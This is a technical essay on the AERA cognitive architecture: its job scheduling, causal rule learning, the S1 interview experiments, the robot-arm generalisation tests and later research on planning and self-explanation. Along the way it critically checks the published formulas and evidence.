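Textbook forward chaining derives everything that follows from the facts, but AERA has to act in real time and may not have time to do this. Each match between an input and a rule creates a job. The system keeps re-ranking the waiting jobs while several processing threads take the highest-ranked ones, so jobs that stay near the bottom may never run.

The ranking starts with the urgency of the input, which depends on how much time remains until the end of its interval:

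urgency = 1 − time left / (longest time left of any input + U),

where U is a small positive constant. If the longest time left is 9 seconds and U is 1 second, an input with 5 seconds left has an urgency of 0.5, and one with 1 second left has 0.9. The constant ensures that even the least urgent input scores above zero.

Once a deadline has passed, the time left is zero and the formula gives the goal the highest urgency, 1, but the accompanying text in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an expired goal an urgency of zero. The text is probably right about how the system should behave, since working on an expired goal is pointless, and the executive cancels its remaining jobs anyway.

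AERA multiplies an input's urgency by its likelihood to get its *expected value*. A prediction of light with a likelihood of 0.72 and an urgency of 0.5 has an expected value of 0.36. For goals, AERA adjusts the likelihood to account for predictions that the desired state will come about by other means. If the sun is about to rise, looking for a way to switch on a lamp becomes less worthwhile.

The priority of a job also depends on the rule. For forward chaining it is

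priority = utility of the rule × expected value of the input,

where a rule's utility is the highest expected value among the unachieved goals it has produced, scaled so that the most useful rule in the system scores 1. Backward chaining uses the same formula, except that utility comes from the rule's predictions. Forward chaining therefore favours rules that serve current goals, and backward chaining favours rules that have been producing valuable predictions.

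Suppose light is the only goal in the lamp room and the system has just predicted that current will flow. Two forward jobs are waiting, one for the light rule and one for the meter rule. The light rule has produced the goal "current flows" and has a utility of 1, the highest in the system. If the prediction's likelihood is 0.9 and its urgency is 0.5, the light rule's job has a priority of 0.45. The meter rule has produced no goals. The formula does not define its utility in that case, but if its utility is zero, its job's priority is also zero, and the executive can cancel a job when its priority reaches zero.

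AERA may therefore never predict that the meter will turn, even though it has a reliable rule for it. The absence of that prediction from the trace doesn't show that the system lacks the rule.

### Simulation before commitment

A goal often has several possible causes, and some of them have unwanted effects. AERA therefore marks each new sub-goal as simulated and tries to predict its consequences before acting on it.

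Suppose the system in the dark room has a second goal, to keep the electricity meter from turning. It can produce light with the mains switch or a battery lamp. Chaining backward from light, it derives both as simulated sub-goals. It then supposes that each has succeeded and chains forward. From "switch on" it predicts current, light and a turning meter, so the second goal would fail. From the battery lamp it predicts only light. The meter rule has a good chance of running because the second goal matches its right pattern and produces the sub-goal "no current". Without a goal concerning the meter, the system might not have predicted this side effect.

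In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, the system resolves such conflicts by comparing expected values. If keeping the meter still is worth more than having light, it drops the attempt to use the switch, and otherwise goes ahead. Nivel and Thórisson's stricter version discards any plan that would defeat a goal the system has already committed to. Under either version, the system can use the battery lamp. It also drops a sub-goal if a more valuable one is already expected to bring about the same result.

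In Nivel and Thórisson's procedure, AERA commits to every sub-goal that removes an obstacle, but only to the best of the alternative sub-goals for producing an effect. To produce light, for example, it needs only the best of the available causes. But if it has rules by which a power cut and a broken bulb each lead to darkness, it has to prevent both.

All this happens within a time limit that depends on how soon the goal is due. The executive spends half of that time chaining backward and the rest chaining forward from the deepest sub-goals it has reached. The system can miss a side effect that appears only after a long chain, or any effect for which it has no rule.

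In a demonstration on the OpenAERA project's website, a robot hand holding a cube has to move a sphere. According to the site, the simulation produces several sequences of steps, and the system commits to one that starts by releasing the cube.

Nivel and Thórisson describe simulation as hidden from the system. The executive uses simulation results to choose a sub-goal, but AERA's rules cannot match those results the way they match instantiated models from ordinary runs. The system can therefore learn from what it did, but it has no access to the alternatives it rejected or the predictions that counted against them.

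### Assumptions about what has already happened

When an observation rather than a goal matches the right-hand pattern of a rule, AERA produces an assumption. For example, if a sensor reports light, AERA assumes there was a current a tenth of a second earlier, using the backward guards to calculate the time. The switch rule can then add the assumption that the switch was on.

Assumptions add causes that no sensor reported. Even if the switch is out of sight in another room, AERA can assume that it is on at a definite time. Since an assumption is a fact, it can also match the left pattern of a rule and lead to predictions. For example, if AERA assumes that current is flowing, it could predict that the meter will advance in a few seconds.

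*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* is unclear about how to calculate an assumption's likelihood. It refers to section 5.2.4 for the details, but that section is about the monitors that check goals. Elsewhere it states that the likelihood is "computed as for a goal" and cites Equation 7, which gives the priority of a backward chaining job. Neither reference appears to lead to a likelihood formula for assumptions. Nivel and Thórisson's specification is clearer, and calculates an assumption's confidence exactly as it does a sub-goal's, by multiplying the rule's success rate by the confidence of the input.

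With the reliabilities from the lamp example, observing light gives "current flows" a likelihood of 0.8 and "switch on" 0.72, the same as when light was the goal. But the light rule's reliability reflects how often light followed current. To explain an observed light, we would instead need to know how often current was flowing when there was light.

The difference can reverse the ranking of two causes. Suppose the system has also seen the battery lamp on five times, always with light and never at the same time as the mains lamp. The battery rule has a reliability of 5/6, or about 0.83, against 0.8 for the rule from current to light. This ranking is sensible when the goal is light, because the battery lamp has never failed. But the battery lamp also ranks first when the system observes light and supposes a cause, although it was responsible on only 5 of the 13 occasions with light and the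 mains lamp on the other 8. Without the extra 1, which Nivel and Thórisson leave out, the reliabilities are 1 and 0.89, and the order is the same.

Even a single rule can lead to several competing assumptions. If a robot observes its hand at position 35, the lifting rule is compatible with a start at 25 and a lift of 10, a start at 30 and a lift of 5, or any other pair that sums to 35.

AERA uses simulation and rules of commitment to choose among competing sub-goals, but its account of backward chaining describes no comparable procedure for choosing among assumptions. The confidence formula also doesn't allow one observation to strengthen an assumption derived from another. For example, a turning electricity meter is evidence that the light comes from mains current rather than a battery lamp. But in AERA, the light and the meter match different rules and produce separate assumptions of current,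 each with a confidence based only on its own rule.

A false assumption could also lower the score of a correct rule. Suppose the light comes from the battery lamp, but the system assumes there is current and predicts that the meter will advance. When the meter stays still, the monitor counts a failure against the meter rule, even though only the rule's input was wrong. The executive then cancels whatever it derived from the failed prediction, which gives some protection to rules applied later. But it creates monitors only for predictions and goals, so nothing checks the assumption directly.

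The documentation also does not make clear how AERA records an assumption. Nivel and Thórisson's specification requires a marker for every output of a rule, which should include assumptions, but its description of the marker mentions only goals and predictions. The OpenAERA README lists 37 functions, including predictions, simulated goals and commitment to sub-goals, but none derives an assumption. Every backward step in the list produces a goal or a command.

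## How AERA learns its rules, and what its dialogue experiments showed

An AERA system looks for a new rule when one of its predictions fails or when it reaches a goal that none of its rules predicted. Otherwise, it only updates the scores and pre-conditions of its existing rules.

### From a surprise to a rule

For every goal and every prediction, the executive creates a small program called a targeted pattern extractor. As *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* describes it, the extractor stores other inputs in a buffer until the goal or prediction falls due. Suppose the system has a goal of light but no rule about what produces light. While it waits, sensors report that a door has opened and then that someone has turned on the switch, and the room lights up. At the deadline, the extractor works through its buffer:

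1. If an existing rule predicted the light, the extractor stops, because there is nothing to explain.
2. It removes any input that set off an existing rule or that already belongs to a composite state.
3. It sorts the remaining inputs by time.
4. For each remaining input, it creates a job that tries to build a rule with that input as the cause and light as the effect.

The job replaces specific values, such as the time and the number of the lamp, with variables. If several inputs held at the same time, it combines them into a composite state and uses that as the cause. In this example, the system would learn two competing rules, one from the door to the light and one from the switch to the light. The designers describe this as closer to guessing than to proving, and their heuristic is "time precedence indicates causality". The system relies on its prediction monitors to identify the wrong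 guesses. After the door has opened a few times without the light coming on, the door rule's reliability falls.

Building rules competes with other jobs for processor time. For failed predictions, its priority depends on how far the system's performance has slipped:

learning incentive = L × (best success rate so far − current success rate),

where L is a constant and the drop has to exceed a threshold. If predictions of light were once right 90 per cent of the time and are now right 80 per cent of the time, the incentive is 0.1 × L. If they have never been right, both rates are zero, and so is the incentive to improve them. For goals, the incentive is supposed to grow when the success rate rises without explanation. The printed formula can't produce this, because it subtracts the best rate so far from the current one, and the result is never above zero.

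### Fitting the numbers

A new rule also needs guards, and the executive has a short list of linear templates for them. In the table, the period is the time from the start of the cause to the start of the effect, and c is a constant that the system computes from the observed values.

| Template, forward direction | Something it could describe |
|---|---|
| T₂ = T₀ + period | light that starts 0.1 seconds after the current |
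| P = Q₁ + Q₂ × period | a ball's new position, from its old position and its speed |
| P = Q₁ + Q₂ (commands only) | a hand's new height, from its old height and the commanded lift |
| P = Q₁ × Q₂ (commands only) | an image's width after a command to magnify it |
| P = c × Q | how far a spring stretches under a given weight |
| P = Q + c | the level in a tank after a fixed amount of water flows in |

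A single event can fit more than one template. If the cause has the value Q = 2 and the effect has the value P = 6, then P = 3 × Q and P = Q + 4 both fit. The next event can distinguish them, because if Q is then 5, the first equation predicts 15 and the second predicts 9.

When the cause does not contain enough information to compute the effect, the extractor takes the next older input in the buffer and builds a second rule, a pre-condition that passes the missing value to the first rule. For example, a system could learn that it needs the hand's starting position to predict where the hand will be after a lift. After a failed prediction, the extractor makes the second rule a negative pre-condition instead. Finally, it deletes any rule that cannot compute when its effect is due, since no monitor could check that rule's predictions.

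### When the earlier event is not the cause

In the lamp room, current turns the electricity meter and lights the lamp a moment later. Suppose the system already has a rule that current turns the meter, but none for light. When the lamp lights unexpectedly, the buffer contains both the current and the turning meter. If followed literally, the procedure removes the current from the buffer because it triggered the meter rule. That leaves the meter as the only candidate, so the system learns that a turning meter causes light.

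This false rule predicts well, which keeps the system from finding a better one. The next time the light comes on, the extractor finds that a rule predicted it and stops. Thórisson and Talbot argue that acting on the rule would show it to be false. But that would happen only if the system had light as a goal, could turn the meter, and chose that method over the others it knows.

The buffer can also miss earlier causes, because it opens only when the system sets the goal or makes the prediction. If the bulb broke an hour before that, the buffer does not contain the report of the breakage when the light fails to appear. Unless a sensor reports the bulb's state again, the extractor will have to attribute the failure to something more recent.

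The designers concede that hidden causes are difficult for AERA, because it learns only from surprises in what it can observe. It also has no curiosity, meaning that it cannot form a hypothesis and set up an experiment to test it. The designers had tried "motor babbling", in which a system makes exploratory movements to see what happens, but they wrote the goals for these movements by hand and injected them at chosen moments. For that reason, they did not allow motor babbling in their demonstration system.

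In *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, Thórisson (2020) later made explicit that causal learning begins with observed correlations. In this theory, the system's first rules are partly incorrect, and it improves them as evidence accumulates. The theory also requires the seed to refer to things the system can observe from the beginning, and any new phenomenon to share at least one observable or inferred feature with what the system already knows.

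### Four buses

Because a new rule contains only variables, it usually applies too widely. The 2013 account illustrates the remedy with a system that wants to get to Reykjavik University. It starts with the rule that any bus, whatever its colour, line number and licence plate, goes there. It then observes four buses:

| Colour | Line | Plate | Went to the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 19 | SX445 | yes |
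| yellow | 19 | KH203 | yes |
| yellow | 14 | PK238 | no |
| yellow | 15 | UH714 | no |

After the first bus, the system stores that exact case as a positive pre-condition on the general rule. The second bus differs only in its plate, so the system replaces the plate with a variable and adds the pre-condition "yellow, line 19, any plate". Two buses support this pre-condition, so its reliability is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

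The third bus produces a negative pre-condition for that exact case. The fourth differs from it in both line and plate, so the system generalises to "yellow, any line, any plate", which predicts failure. Two of the four buses support this, so its reliability is 2/(4 + 1) = 2/5. The system also recalculates the reliability of the line 19 pre-condition, which falls from 2/3 to 2/5.

This drop is odd because the line 19 pre-condition had not failed. It did not apply to the third and fourth buses, which were on other lines. The denominator evidently includes all four buses. AERA's usual reliability formula counts only a rule's own attempts, so it would have left the score at 2/3. Someone reading the scores could easily mistake the drop for evidence against the rule.

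The two generalisations now have the same score but make opposite predictions about the next yellow bus on line 19, so the system adds another rule that stops the broad prediction of failure from overriding the narrower prediction of success.

The plate is also irrelevant to planning. Once the system has replaced it with a variable, it no longer looks for plates when its goal is to get to the university. The original rule doesn't run because it still requires a plate, but the bus arrives anyway. This unpredicted success leads the extractor to build a simpler rule that includes only colour and line. The rule keeps colour because all four buses were yellow, and the system has no evidence that a blue bus on line 19 would go to the same place.

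AERA treats timing similarly. When a generalised pre-condition matches new cases, the system recalculates the pre-condition's time guards from the average of the observed intervals. Otherwise, a rule that predicted an effect at an exact microsecond would almost always fail.

### How rules lose their place

Every surprise can add several rules, most of them wrong, so AERA depends on removing the bad ones. It does this mainly with the two reliability thresholds, silencing a rule that falls below the first and deleting one that falls below the second, which is lower. When the executive deletes a rule, it also deletes the monitors and other programs that handled the rule's output. A new rule usually has a lower reliability than an established one and has little influence until more evidence accumulates. In the bus example, the observations that suggested a pre-condition also count as its first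 successes, so its initial score does not come from an independent test.

A garbage collector can also delete the rules that have gone unused the longest, and a system short of processing power can raise both thresholds to reduce its workload. AERA may therefore lose a rule about a rare event even if the rule is correct.

The designers contrast this with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. AERA tries small changes without such proof and keeps those that perform best, though in a misleading environment even those may all be useless.

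Gary Drescher's schema mechanism, published in 1991, also built up causal knowledge from a small starting point. Drescher based it on Jean Piaget's theory of how infants learn. Johnston (2023), in *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, describes a schema as a context, an action and a result, for example seeing the hand at position X, moving it backward and then seeing it at position Y. Drescher's program found results by marginal attribution, which compares how often something happens after an action with how often it happens otherwise. This gives some protection against coincidence before the program accepts a rule, whereas AERA can build a rule from one event and test it later. Drescher's program could also invent "synthetic items" to represent conditions it could not observe directly, which the 2013 version of AERA has trouble with.

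Every schema includes an action by the system itself, but the cause in an AERA rule can be any event, including something another person does. An AERA system can therefore learn by watching.

### Two experiments with S1

The developers tested this with an agent called S1, which had to learn both roles in an interview by watching two people. The participants sat in front of separate screens and saw each other as avatars across a virtual table. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones recorded their voices. S1 received their movements and the words recognised from their speech in real time. S1 then took the place of one participant. In both experiments, the participants were developers of the system, who improvised within an agreed set of behaviours and occasionally made mistakes.

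In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres around the table, with instructions such as "take the cube" and "put it there". The vocabulary was about a dozen words, and the interviewee did not speak. S1's seed contained:

- four commands (move the hand, grab, release and point);
- categories for sorting its observations, such as object type, colour, speech and the role of each participant;
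- rules for what the commands do, for example that a grabbed object becomes attached to the hand;
- top-level goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which S1 could recognise from a "thank you" or a new question.

S1 watched for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns, and then played both roles without an error. It had learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person, and that it had to grab an object before moving it. It connected the word "there" with pointing. It also learned to interpret "it" as the object that attracted the most attention, meaning the target of its most valuable goals.

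The second experiment was an interview about recycling. The table held items such as an aluminium can, a glass bottle and a newspaper, and the participants discussed what the items were made of and how to recycle them. They combined 100 words in many ways, in sentences such as "Glass is made by melting together several minerals." S1 received no grammar and no list of sentences. It started from the same seed as before, plus rules that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak and the interviewee for speaking. After observing about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, S1 again made no errors in either role. It put words in the right order, gave suitable answers, and pointed at or picked up objects at the right moments.

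The best evidence that S1 had learned more than a fixed sequence was how it handled a time limit. S1 had seen an interviewer interrupt the interviewee near the end of an interview because time was running out. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would run over time, so it interrupted the human.

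### How much the dialogues established

The count of zero errors comes from inspecting videos of S1's conversations. Experienced coders annotated the recordings for a separate analysis, but *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* does not say who checked the videos for errors or whether the checkers were independent of the project. In the first experiment, the videos were about as long as the observation period. If the pace was also the same, S1 had about 17 turns in each role, and an agent that got one turn in ten wrong would have roughly a one-in-six chance of getting through 17 turns without a mistake. The second experiment is stronger evidence because its recordings lasted tens of minutes each, although S1 was still talking to one of the people it had learned from.

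The separate analysis looked for t-patterns, sequences of events that recur with similar timing more often than chance would explain. The most frequent sequence was a question followed by an answer, both in conversations with S1 and in those between humans only. One pattern of 49 events appeared in all the conditions and covered 77 per cent of their combined time. The human conversations also contained more complex patterns that S1's did not. The shared patterns support the claim that S1 had learned the rhythm of an interview, but the timing of an answer doesn't show whether its content is right.

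The developers wanted to build a system whose rules capture real cause and effect, and they concluded that S1's rules were very reliable and correctly represented the relations between the things it dealt with. But the experiments could hardly have revealed a rule with the wrong cause, because S1's task was to behave exactly as the humans had. Suppose an interviewer always looked at the table before asking a question, and S1 wrongly learned that this look was necessary to get an answer. S1 would look at the table too, the human would answer, and the behaviour would look correct on video. To detect the false rule, the developers would have had to see whether S1 could conduct the interview without looking at the table, or examine the rule itself. Conversation also favours a learner that takes the earlier event as the cause, because questions usually do prompt the answers that follow them.

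According to the abstract of a 2014 paper, reproduced on Thórisson's web page *Kristinn R Thorisson*, S1 learned the semantics of complex sentences as well as their syntax. S1 clearly linked words to objects, gestures and suitable replies. But its seed rewarded an interviewee for speaking, so S1 could say how people make glass without a causal rule about minerals or melting.

Neither experiment tested whether a person could understand what S1 had learned, for example by asking someone to predict its next action from its rules or to find the rule behind a particular remark. The developers also did not compare S1 with a system that learned only sequences and timings, so the results do not show how much its causal rules contributed.

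Between the two experiments, AERA's vocabulary grew from about a dozen words to 100, while its observation time grew 480-fold. The developers attributed the steep rise in observation time to the number of possible sentences and acknowledged that it was too early to say how well AERA would scale.

### Later tests with a robot arm

AERA's *Publications*, the project's own list, groups two 2014 papers on S1 under evaluation and demonstration, alongside three works on how to evaluate AI systems. *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy* (Sheikhlar and Thórisson, 2024) tested causal learning more directly, using OpenAERA to control a simulated robot arm that had to grasp objects of different shapes and sizes.

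In the first phase, the researchers guided the arm to pick up two cubes. The arm used one command to open the gripper slightly for the small cube and another to open it wider for the large one. From this, OpenAERA learned a rule for each command, with a pre-condition that described the cube. These rules have a context, a command and a result, much like Drescher's schemas. However, Sheikhlar and Thórisson point out that AERA's rules also carry a confidence value, so evidence can count against them.

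In the second phase, the arm had to grasp spheres and a cylinder. The existing pre-conditions required a cube, so the normal planner could not use either rule. The researchers had added a method that compares the properties in a pre-condition with those of the new object, drops the ones that don't match and keeps the rest. The new rule's initial confidence is

confidence of the new rule = (matching properties / all properties compared) × confidence of the old rule.

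For the large sphere, three of the four facts in the old pre-condition matched and only the shape did not, so the new pre-condition started with a score of 0.75. OpenAERA then used it to choose the wide grip, and the score rose when the grasp succeeded.

The researchers conclude the system learned that size matters for choosing a grip. This result is easier to check than S1's, because the arm either holds the object or doesn't. But all the new objects had an unfamiliar shape and a familiar size, so a method that drops whatever fails to match was bound to drop shape and keep size. If the new objects had been cubes of an unfamiliar size, the same method would have kept shape and dropped size, and only a failed grasp could have revealed the mistake.

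Sheikhlar's doctoral thesis on the same method, *Autonomous Causal Generalization* (2024), adds an experiment called AlignGrab, in which OpenAERA learns a negative pre-condition from a failure. The examiners accepted the thesis but remarked that more complex and diverse examples would have strengthened it. The paper on the first grasping experiment also leaves scalability and real-world use to future work. OpenAERA's website nevertheless describes AERA as having demonstrated domain-independent learning of complex tasks, which is a broad claim given that the evidence is two kinds of interview and a few simulated robot tasks.

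These grasping experiments appear to be the most recent published tests of AERA's causal learning. In 2025, according to dblp's *18th AGI 2025*, Chloe Schaff and Thórisson presented a paper on the requirements for machines that do conceptual engineering design. Another 2025 paper, listed on the bibliography page *Kristinn R. Thórisson*, introduced a benchmark for matching people across historical censuses, but it tested a different reasoning system, NARS.

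## Tracing a decision in AERA from action back to goal

The experiments with S1 and the robot arm tested what AERA could learn to do, not whether a person could later work out the reason for one of its decisions. Rörbeck (2022), in *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis that Thórisson supervised at Reykjavik University, examines this question using a small simulated task. To follow the run, Rörbeck used the AERA Visualizer, which translates AERA's rules, predictions and goals back into readable code and displays what happened in each time frame.

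### The robot hand and the sphere

A simulated robot hand that can move, grab and release is holding a cube. The goal is to get a sphere to position 15. AERA derives the sub-goal "hand at position 0" from this goal, then derives the command "move the hand by −25" from the sub-goal.

Someone who wants to know why the hand moved can follow these links from the command to the sub-goal and then to the goal. But the links are not enough to check the decision, because the distance depends on where the hand started, which the thesis does not state. If AERA used the usual rule for moves, in which the new position is the old one plus the distance, the hand started at 25. The sphere was presumably at 0.

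The rules about grabbing explain why the hand has to go to the sphere at all. Rörbeck gives three, labelled M2, M3 and M4:

- M2: if the hand receives the command to grab, it will hold the object;
- M3: M2 will succeed if the hand is empty and in the same position as something that is not a hand;
- M4: if the hand receives the command to release, it will be empty.

M3 is a pre-condition of M2. It accounts for the move to the sphere and for the need to let go of the cube first.

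Rörbeck thinks separating M2 from M3 is useful for explanation. When a lit match starts a forest fire, the match is the cause and oxygen is a background condition. Similarly, M2 contains the command that causes the hand to hold the object, and M3 contains the circumstances in which the command works. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism did not distinguish between its conditions in this way.

The Visualizer can also trace a prediction. When AERA issues the release command, it predicts that the hand will be empty. The Visualizer traces this prediction to M4 and the command that matched its left side, the two items recorded in an instantiated model. Rörbeck calls this a shallow explanation. It identifies the rule that ran, but not whether a programmer supplied it or which observations led AERA to adopt it.

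### When an explanation is good

Rörbeck's own standard for a good explanation is higher. An explanation must serve the purpose it is wanted for and be testable by experiment. For example, if the explanation for a door not opening is that it was locked, someone can test this by unlocking it and trying again.

Which causes an explanation should include also depends on what the listener already knows, but the Visualizer would display the same links to every listener. If a cat is wet because it went outside in the rain, a listener who knows that it is raining needs to be told that the cat went outside, while one who knows only that the cat went outside needs to be told about the rain.

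People also tend to ask why one thing happened rather than another, according to psychology research that Rörbeck draws on. Explaining why AERA chose one sequence of commands over another requires knowing the alternatives it simulated and rejected. A person may be able to find these in the Visualizer, which displays simulation steps. But under Nivel and Thórisson's specification, AERA's own rules cannot access simulation results, so the system itself would lack the information to explain its choice.

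The thesis is inconsistent about whether AERA can already explain itself. Its review of earlier work describes AERA as capable of self-explanation, and its methods chapter says the system gives good explanations. The chapter that analyses the hand task is more cautious, calling it "quite conceivable that AERA could learn to explain itself" if it had a goal to do so. The cautious description fits the evidence better, because in the hand task a person reads the links, while AERA receives no question and produces no answer. No one checks an explanation by changing the task either, for example by starting with an empty hand to see whether AERA leaves out the release.

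### Planning backward, then forward

A plan for the hand needs numbers, such as −25, that the goal alone does not determine. *Causal reasoning over probabilistic uncertainty* (Eberding and Thórisson, 2023) describes how OpenAERA finds them in two passes. The backward pass identifies the rules the plan needs, and the forward pass computes the commands.

The backward pass starts at the time when the goal is due and works back to the present:

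1. It lists the rules that could run now, because current observations satisfy their pre-conditions.
2. It finds every rule with an effect that includes part of the goal.
3. It fills in whatever values the goal determines, leaves the rest open, and stores the partly completed rule as a requirement.
4. It turns the conditions in that rule's pre-conditions into sub-goals and repeats the search for each of them, until it reaches rules that could run now.

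The forward pass starts from current observations and searches for a rule that can run and matches one of the stored requirements. If the hand is at 25 and the requirement is "hand at 0", it computes the command as 0 − 25 = −25. It then runs the rule forward, predicts that the hand will be at 25 + (−25) = 0, and uses this prediction as an observation for the next step.

Assuming that the hand starts at 25 and the sphere is at 0, the plan for Rörbeck's task would be:

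| Command | Predicted result | Reason for the step |
|---|---|---|
| release | the hand is empty | the hand can grab only when empty |
| move by −25 | the hand is at 0 | the hand can grab only what is in the same position |
| grab | the hand holds the sphere | the sphere will move only with the hand |
| move by 15 | the hand and the sphere are at 15 | this is the goal |

The last step needs two rules, one for the hand and one for whatever the hand is holding. Eberding and Thórisson keep them separate so that each rule involves only a few variables and is easy to inspect. The task as Rörbeck describes it ends with another release, although the goal "sphere at 15" does not require one.

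The right-hand column comes from the backward pass and the other two from the forward pass, so checking a command requires both records. The backward record shows that the hand had to be at 0, and the forward record shows where the hand was when AERA computed the distance.

The published algorithm appears to contain an error. When the backward pass reaches a rule that can run immediately, it moves on without storing the rule as a requirement. The forward pass searches only stored requirements, so an implementation that followed the steps literally would never find the first action. OpenAERA presumably stores these rules too, since its planner does produce commands.

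### Noise in a plan

Eberding and Thórisson's main proposal is a calculation that estimates how far a predicted value may be from the true one because of errors in sensors and motors. A sensor may report that the hand is at 25 when it is at 25.2, and a command to move by 10 may move it by 9.9. AERA's likelihoods do not capture these errors because they depend on how often a rule has been right.

It measures this uncertainty as a variance, the average squared error. For a single quantity, such as the hand's position, a rule and its accompanying uncertainty formula are:

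x₁ = F × x₀ + C × u

P₁ = F² × P₀ + C² × P_command + Q

Here x₀ and x₁ are the old and new positions, u is the command, and F and C are fixed numbers in the rule. P₀ and P₁ are the variances of the two positions, P_command is the variance the motor adds, and Q covers any other disturbance. For the hand, F and C are both 1. Eberding and Thórisson leave Q out for now, so each move adds the motor's variance to the variance of the old position.

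To take an illustration, suppose the position sensor has a variance of 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2, and each move adds 0.01. The hand's plan contains two moves. The variance is

0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 after the first move, and

0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 after the second.

If the goal allows a variance of at most 0.05, the plan is not precise enough. The backward pass can show the same problem by subtraction. To finish at 0.05, the hand must have a variance of at most 0.04 before the second move and 0.03 before the first, but the sensor's variance is 0.04.

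AERA would then change the plan to make smaller movements and observe the result before continuing. If it takes a new sensor reading after the first move, the second move starts from 0.04 again and ends at 0.05, just within the limit. Smaller movements also reduce the motor's error.

The same calculation can keep a robot away from forbidden positions. In one example, a robot has to move sideways and then upward through a narrow space, and an imprecise first move could take it into a forbidden area. The forward pass estimates how likely this is. If the likelihood is too high, the system can choose another route, shorten its movements, or abandon the plan and search backward again, assuming that this chain of rules will not work. In a trace, this calculation would explain why a robot made five short moves instead of one long one.

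The method assumes that:

- every rule is linear;
- every variable is continuous, like a position, and unlike a switch that is either on or off;
- errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve;
- sensors can measure every variable directly.

The last assumption excludes hidden causes, which AERA already had difficulty learning about. Leaving out Q also means that if the hand ends up far from its predicted position, the system treats this as evidence that the rule is wrong, even if someone bumped the table.

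The backward equations also need correction, because they are exact only when F is 1, as it is for the hand. Suppose a rule doubles the old value and adds the command, so that a starting value of 3 and a command of 4 give 10. From a result of 10, the printed equation gives a starting value of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 instead of 3.

OpenAERA already had both planning passes in 2023, but not the uncertainty calculation. Eberding and Thórisson show how to add it but report no experiments with it.

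### The explanation hypothesis

So far the explanations have been for people outside the system. Thórisson (2021), in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, argues that a learning system needs explanations for its own use. The hypothesis is that a system must generate explanations to learn about a wide range of unfamiliar things without a teacher.

The argument starts from a learner that knows almost nothing about a new phenomenon. Many of its first hypotheses will be wrong, and some will contradict each other. The learner has to work out which of its existing knowledge is relevant before it can form hypotheses, since nobody can do this in advance for a new phenomenon. It then has to weigh the evidence for and against each hypothesis to choose among them. Thórisson classes both activities as abduction and calls a coherent set of such arguments an explanation,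 so this kind of learning requires explanation.

An explanation in this sense has to be useful, but it doesn't have to be certain. Thórisson's example is that flamingos are pink because of the carotene in the plants they eat. Someone can test this by changing the birds' diet, and if their colour changes, the explanation has proved useful for getting things done.

Thórisson argues that a system cannot learn without some form of reasoning, because any learner has to compare parts of its knowledge and decide which to revise. He considers any process with this result functionally equivalent to reasoning, however a designer implements it. Even a rabbit finding its way through a forest relies on internal explanations, though it cannot express them or examine how it produced them.

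This reply protects the hypothesis by defining "explanation" very broadly, and AERA shows why that is a problem. Thórisson cites the system's work on human–robot interaction as the only known demonstration of the kind of learning in question. But AERA learns by generating candidate rules in which earlier events cause later ones, and discarding the rules that predict badly. Either this counts as explanation, and the hypothesis excludes very few learners, or AERA has learned without explanation, at least on the modest scale of its demonstrations. Thórisson leaves the empirical case to future research. A useful test would compare two versions of one system, with and without an explicit step for comparing hypotheses.

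Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not guarantee a readable trace. A rabbit's internal explanations, for example, are of no use to an observer. Thórisson argues that a general learner must be able to inspect its own knowledge, but that could mean only the rules it has learned, not the process that chose among them.

Thorisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* lists a 2023 follow-up with Rörbeck and two other co-authors. The follow-up evaluates a system's explanations by whether they uncover hidden patterns, identify the causal chains that matter, and expose false background assumptions. It also presents AERA as an implemented system that can explain its own behaviour and knowledge. Rörbeck's analysis of the hand task had treated this ability as a possibility a year earlier.

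### Thirst, a snake and a stone

A record of goals and rules shows how a plan is supposed to work. *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) proposes that the record should also include what could prevent the plan from working and how the system plans to respond.

They use assumption-based argumentation, in which an argument consists of rules and the assumptions it depends on. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the opposite of one of the other's assumptions. A plan is an argument that certain actions will lead to the goal. It is valid only if the system can counter every attack it can find with an argument against the attacker. An attack must also apply at the time the plan covers. A snake on a path in the morning is not an argument against walking there in the evening, unless there is reason to think it will stay.

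The paper illustrates this with an agent that needs water:

1. The agent's permanent goal is to remain in a stable state. Thirst attacks this goal.
2. Walking to a water hole would prevent thirst, so this plan is a counterattack. The agent sets off along a path.
3. It notices a dark shape ahead. Since it saw a snake nearby earlier, the shape may be the snake, which would keep it from reaching the water. This is an attack on the plan.
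4. The agent throws a stone at the shape. If the shape does not move, the agent concludes that it is not a snake and continues.

When the agent sees the shape, it keeps the existing graph of arguments and looks only for an answer to the new attack, so it does not have to replan the whole trip. Eberding and colleagues suggest that a system could work out a large plan when it has time and repair parts of it when time is short.

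The graph also contains the answers to "why" questions. The agent looks at the dark shape because it may be the snake, which would block the way to the water hole, and without water the agent would become thirsty and unstable. It throws the stone to find out whether the shape will stay still, in which case the agent can walk on.

MYCIN's WHY command also went from a step to the goal behind it. In the snake example, the chain of reasons includes something that has not happened and that the agent wants to rule out. The graph can also contain threats that are not currently present, because the backward search starts from the goal without first considering the agent's situation and so finds every known way the plan could fail. The agent then uses current observations to rule out the attacks that do not apply, but these attacks remain in the graph. A person reading it could see, for example, that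 the agent had considered whether the path was flooded and had dismissed this because the ground was dry.

However, an attack appears in the graph only if the agent has a rule for it. If the agent has never learned about snakes, its graph won't show them as a threat to the plan. The agent's rules can also be wrong. Snakes sometimes lie still when a stone lands near them, and an agent that believes they always move will walk on, with a clear but mistaken reason for thinking it is safe. Eberding and colleagues accept this, and define an explanation as relative to the agent's experience, including any false beliefs. For Rörbeck, the best explanation also depends on what the listener doesn't know. Eberding and colleagues' definition doesn't consider the listener, so an argument graph for a long plan could count as complete and still be too large for anyone to read.

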